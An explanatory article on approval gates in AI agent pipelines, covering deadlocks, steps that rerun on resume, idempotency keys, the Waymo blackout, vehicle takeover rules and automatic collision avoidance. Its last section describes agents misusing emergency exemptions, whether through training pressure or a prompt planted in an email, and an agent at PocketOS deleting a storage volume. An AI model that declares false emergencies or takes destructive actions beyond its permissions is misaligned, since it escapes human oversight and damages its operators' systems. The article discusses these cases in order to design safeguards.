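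A database can find such a loop by recording which transaction is waiting for which. In the blocking method that Agrawal and colleagues simulated, the software checked this record whenever a transaction had to wait, and restarted the youngest transaction in any loop. An agent pipeline usually records that the pricing agent is waiting for the manager, but it has no record that the manager is waiting for the budget, because only the manager knows that. An approval form could offer a third answer besides yes and no, "waiting for", with a field to name the missing decision. The software could then detect the loop and put the two reviewers in touch.

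Agents can't be relied on to avoid deadlocks by talking to each other. *DPBench* (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which diners share forks and each needs two to eat. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six models never deadlocked. When they acted simultaneously after exchanging one round of messages, they still deadlocked in 86.7% of 30 trials. The puzzle is built to cause deadlocks, so ordinary pipelines should have far fewer, but the result is a reason to fix the order of approvals in advance. Developers can also check a design for deadlocks before using it. *TraceFix* (2026) has a model write coordination rules for 48 tasks, then checks them with a program that explores the possible orders of events.

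### Steps that run twice

Resuming a run can damage shared state even if nothing has changed during the pause, because some frameworks repeat work. LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino*, a step in the Eino framework also runs again after an interrupt, and its original input is replaced with an empty value unless the developer has saved it. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) keeps the results of tools that finished successfully and reruns any that didn't. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* warns that a tool may therefore run more than once, and advises developers to guard against duplicates in tools that make purchases.

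A tool can succeed without the framework recording it. If the supplier reserves 500 units and the connection drops before its confirmation arrives, the stock agent's request looks like a failure, and running it again reserves another 500.

Idempotent actions, which have the same result whether done once or twice, are safe before an interrupt. Setting a price to $40 is idempotent, but reserving 500 more units or sending an email isn't. LangChain warns against asking a person repeatedly inside one step until the answer is valid. The first reply makes the framework replay one round of the loop, the second reply two rounds, and so on, so five replies cause 15 replayed rounds. If each round emails the person's colleagues before asking, every replayed round emails them again.

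Splitting a step in two avoids some of this, because the framework saves the completed first part before the second part pauses. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that splitting steps feels like unnecessary ceremony. The developer had found an internal marker for resumed runs, but LangGraph also sets that marker when it retries a failed step, so the marker can't reliably identify a resume.

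An idempotency key makes a repeated request harmless even if the action isn't idempotent. The stock agent's software creates a unique label, such as "summer-sale-stock-1", saves it in the checkpoint and sends it with the reservation. The supplier's system reserves the units and stores the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the stored result without reserving more units.

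This fails if the software creates the label inside the step that runs again, because the second request then gets a new label and looks like a new order. The software can avoid this by deriving the label from something fixed, such as the approval record in *Guarded Commits*. The supplier also has to keep labels for longer than the longest pause. If the model rewrites its request on the second run and asks for 450 units under the old label, the supplier should reject the request and leave a person or the orchestrator to resolve the mismatch.

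### How often agents damage shared state

Published failure rates are high, but it isn't clear how many failures come from shared state. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks in popular benchmarks. They trace many of these failures to agents reading and changing the same data at once. In one collection of failures, 36.9% involved misalignment between agents, which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state. In another, 37.2% involved agents submitting an answer too early and 29.9% involved a failure to agree.

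Those categories also include agents that misunderstood each other. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) argues that existing lists of failures mostly omit database-style faults because current benchmarks don't test shared data that several agents compete to change. If so, Yang and colleagues' figures can't show how common stale reads are.

Experiments that change only how agents share data are more informative. In Yang and colleagues' tests of CAID, a system for coding agents, a single agent succeeded on 57.2% of tasks. A team of agents succeeded on 63.3% when each had its own copy of the files and the system checked their changes before merging them, but on only 55.5% without separate copies. In the *CoAgent* tests, agents with no coordination passed 13% of trials, though Lyu and colleagues chose jobs in which conflicts were likely.

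These experiments involve delays of seconds or minutes and no human approvals, so they don't measure the damage from a pause that lasts a weekend. A company could measure that in its own pipeline by saving the facts behind each approval request, checking them again just before the action runs, and counting how often a change would have led the manager to answer differently.

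## When waiting is the dangerous choice

Waiting for approval is safe only when the pause does no harm beyond the delay. Deleting a database can wait if nobody needs it deleted today, but a car that stops at a junction to ask for help is an obstacle while it waits. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut led driverless taxis to send more questions than the people answering them could handle.

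### The Waymo blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a question to a remote human assistant.

The power cut followed a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. According to Smart Cities Dive, PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

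Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they could cross without help and usually did. But in some cases the software also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car stayed put until somebody answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company added these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

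Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, though Waymo began recalling cars at about 3:00 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:00, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots. However, according to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately.

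On an ordinary day, driverless cars need help at different times and for different reasons, so a small team can handle all their requests. During a blackout, cars need help with the same problem at hundreds of junctions at once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and 829 of its cars drove through the affected area at some point that afternoon or evening.

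The waiting cars then made the problem worse. A car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis, so a slow answer can lead to new requests. A slow manager in an office delays the work but doesn't usually have this effect. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to images of Waymo's cars blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may mean answering one particular car first, and a system that handles each car separately can't identify which one.

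### What the figures count

The company, the city and the press have published figures that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11:00 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes by those cars |
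| At least 63 | Times that someone had to retrieve a car by hand |
| At least 3 | Cars that directly hindered emergency services |

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 were in the area, so that must be the number of stops, almost two per car on average. Waymo reports that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. If the other stops were the 63 retrievals, the share is 96.05%, which is consistent with both accounts.

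The 1,593 stops cover every stop of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help, whether or not a dark signal was the cause. Waymo notes that the total may include ordinary traffic jams, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. But Waymo was slow to publish the number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company withheld it as a trade secret at a conference on 9 January. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later.

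A few cars that got in the way of emergency crews did the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff, who knew which cars were blocking an emergency, made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

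### Management failure or design failure

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The company couldn't help so many cars at once, and in his view it should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. That would have been up to 55 minutes earlier by Waymo's timeline, or several hours earlier by Carroll's.

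Suspending the service takes time too. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company didn't cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations.

Smith puts more weight on the design of the car. Engineers call the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not qualify. More remote assistants would have shortened the wait, and stopping in a better place would have made it less harmful. Only stopping in a better place would still help if the cars couldn't reach anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo blames the delays on the backlog, not lost connections, but an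 earthquake could cut off every car at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and it can also mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. One human decision about the outage replaces a separate approval for every crossing. The drawback is that nobody double-checks the individual crossings, and Waymo's filing doesn't include figures on how often a remote assistant had told a car not to go.

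These changes deal with dark signals, but cars can get stuck for other reasons. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Even a harmless pause can become harmful if it lasts too long. On 18 November, several cars caused jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo announced that it would pause rides in advance (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). A car that is already in its depot when the storm arrives is in a safe hold, unlike one that stops in a flooded street.

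### What carries over to software agents

The blackout is poor evidence about how delay passes from one agent to the next in a pipeline. The robotaxis shared only the roads and a support team, and no car needed another car's result.

Suppose 200 agents share one group of reviewers. A payment company's system fails, and each agent asks whether it may switch to the backup provider. If the approval software groups requests that have the same cause, a reviewer can answer all 200 with one decision. Otherwise, reviewers have to open them one by one while new ones arrive.

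The blocked junctions are a looser analogy. A paused agent usually blocks nothing, because the software can save its state and shut it down. It resembles a stalled car only when it holds something that others need, such as a locked record, or has left a job half done, such as moving customers' files between two servers. An agent in that position should finish or undo the current step and release what it holds before waiting for an answer.

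### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Engineers have long had to plan for people who don't respond. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and brake by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver sits at the wheel but doesn't have to drive. If the car meets a situation it can't handle, it asks the driver to take over, and the regulation sets out what follows:

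1. The car keeps driving while it asks. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop.
2. After four seconds at most, it has to make the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after it first asked. It turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane. It aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

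At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after it asks for help. If nobody responds, stopping at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The car must therefore be able to drive itself safely for more than half a kilometre after asking. Waymo's cars had no such fallback while they waited at dark junctions.

The regulation also makes it more likely that someone can answer, by requiring the car to monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements. If the car hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver. After 15 more seconds without a response, it must signal the driver to take over. An approval system could similarly check that an approver is on duty before it starts a job that will need approval.

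Two kinds of event are too urgent for the ten-second wait. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves at once. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, but the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures qualify.

The rules have been in force since January 2021, but they are a design standard and don't show how many crashes the manoeuvre has prevented. A newer regulation for vehicles with no driver to ask may produce better evidence, because it requires manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their systems perform on the road (UN News, 2026). A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

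### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has to act even faster, and it has a track record. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns because the force drains blood from the brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts total incapacitation at 28 seconds, and a pilot who has blacked out can't hear an alarm.

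Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G. His F-16 fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and made it climb. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the pilot doesn't react to its warning, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 G and then hands back control.

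The hard part was choosing when the system should intervene. If it acts too early, it interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), test pilots flew towards the ground under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. This gave the engineers the latest moment at which a pilot in control would normally act. The time between that moment and the last point at which the aircraft can still clear the ground is called the nuisance budget. The system intervenes only within this period, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely overrides a pilot's deliberate decision.

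The published totals differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes 15 people, which would match AFRL's 12 plus the pilots in three F-22 incidents. Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement. Lockheed Martin considered only one of the F-22 incidents a definite save, while the Air Force's safety centre counted all three.

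The false alarm rate seems low. One pilot said on Fighter Sweep that his unit had three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours. This is informal evidence from a single unit, but air forces continue to adopt the system. Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than most software does. It guards against one danger, which it can measure accurately, with one manoeuvre that pilots already use. A company whose agents can fail in many ways will find it harder to identify a response that is nearly always right.

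### A test for unsafe waiting

A simple calculation shows when a system should act without an answer. Suppose serious harm will occur in *H* minutes if nobody acts, and a protective action takes *m* minutes to work. A person has *H* − *m* minutes to reply. Let *F* be the chance that a reply comes in that time, *p* the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *K* the loss from acting on a false alarm.

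If the time runs out without a reply, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*K*. The system should act if the first is larger. Compared with waiting indefinitely, a rule that lets it act at the last moment is worth

(1 − *F*) × [*pL* − (1 − *p*)*K*].

Containing an intruder on a computer network is a good software example, shown here with invented figures. An alert suggests that an intruder has taken over an employee's computer and will reach the customer database in 20 minutes. Cutting the computer off takes five minutes, so a security analyst has 15 minutes to reply. At the earlier rate of two replies an hour, the chance of a reply in time is 39%. Suppose one alert in five is real, a stolen database costs $100,000, and cutting off an innocent employee costs $1,000. A rule that cuts the computer off when no reply arrives in time is then worth about $11,600 per alert.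 At 3:00 a.m., with no analyst on duty, it is worth $19,200. If an analyst is watching the screen and replies in time in 99% of cases, it is worth only $192. A false alarm costs so much less than a stolen database that the rule pays off even if only 1% of alerts are real.

The Elastic workflow described earlier gives a person 24 hours to decide about a suspicious computer and leaves it connected if nobody has decided by then. That wait would be far too long if the deadline were 20 minutes. If the damage grows by the minute rather than all at once, the software should usually act well before the deadline.

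Waiting for approval is unsafe when harm grows during the wait, the system can't safely stay in its current state, and an answer probably won't come in time. If the system can reach a state where it can pause safely, it should do that first and then wait for the answer.

| Case | Does harm grow? | Is the paused state safe? | Is a timely answer likely? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database nobody needs to delete | No | Yes | Doesn't matter | Wait |
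| The retailer's price cut, on a Friday evening | Yes, when the supplier's hold lapses | Only if the retailer extends the hold | No | Extend the hold, then wait |
| A robotaxi at a dark junction during a blackout | Yes | No | No | Cross as at a four-way stop, or park out of traffic |
| A suspicious computer at 3:00 a.m. | Yes | No | No | Cut it off and wake an analyst |
| A diving F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Yes | No | No | Pull up |

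The robotaxi might have passed the test at noon, when remote assistants were still answering promptly, and failed it at 5:30. The software therefore has to keep checking how long replies are taking, because a rule that a developer sets on a quiet day can be wrong when replies slow down.

### Who decides what is urgent

An agent allowed to skip an approval gate in an emergency could call anything an emergency. It might do so by mistake, because its training rewarded finished tasks, or because an attacker planted an urgent-sounding instruction in an email. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume to fix a credential mismatch, and a rule allowing urgent repairs could easily have covered that. Under such a rule, the gate would depend on the same judgement it is supposed to check.

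This is a good reason not to let agents declare emergencies, but a weaker argument against emergency actions, because people can define those in advance without letting the agent decide when they apply. Auto GCAS works this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its requirements. The system may not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off, and the system records data about every activation.

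A company could apply similar limits to its software:

- **Trigger:** separate software that the agent can't change measures the danger.
- **Action:** the response only stops or isolates something. It never deletes, pays or publishes.
- **Duration:** the response lasts a fixed time and alerts a person immediately, who can reverse it.

Suppose the retailer's $4 price, with its misplaced decimal point, has gone live and 250 customers an hour are ordering. If the retailer honours those orders, it loses $11,500 an hour compared with selling at $50. When a product is priced below cost, a monitoring program could hide it for an hour and phone the manager. The program couldn't choose a new price, so an agent that triggered it would gain nothing beyond hiding the product.

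Narrow rules still leave some risks. An attacker who can fake the trigger could use it to shut down computers or products, so the company should limit how many the software can take offline without human approval. False alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and the test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed cared most about avoiding false alarms. If the system works well, pilots may instead trust it too much and fly more aggressively. A company could similarly trust its automatic protection too much and leave nobody on call at night.

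A list written in advance will also miss some emergencies. Waymo had planned for a dark traffic signal, but not for a third of the city losing power while its remote assistants couldn't keep up. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. A company that runs agents can rehearse the same conditions in a test environment by having every agent request approval at once while no reviewer answers. It can then check which agents have stopped in a state that gets worse.
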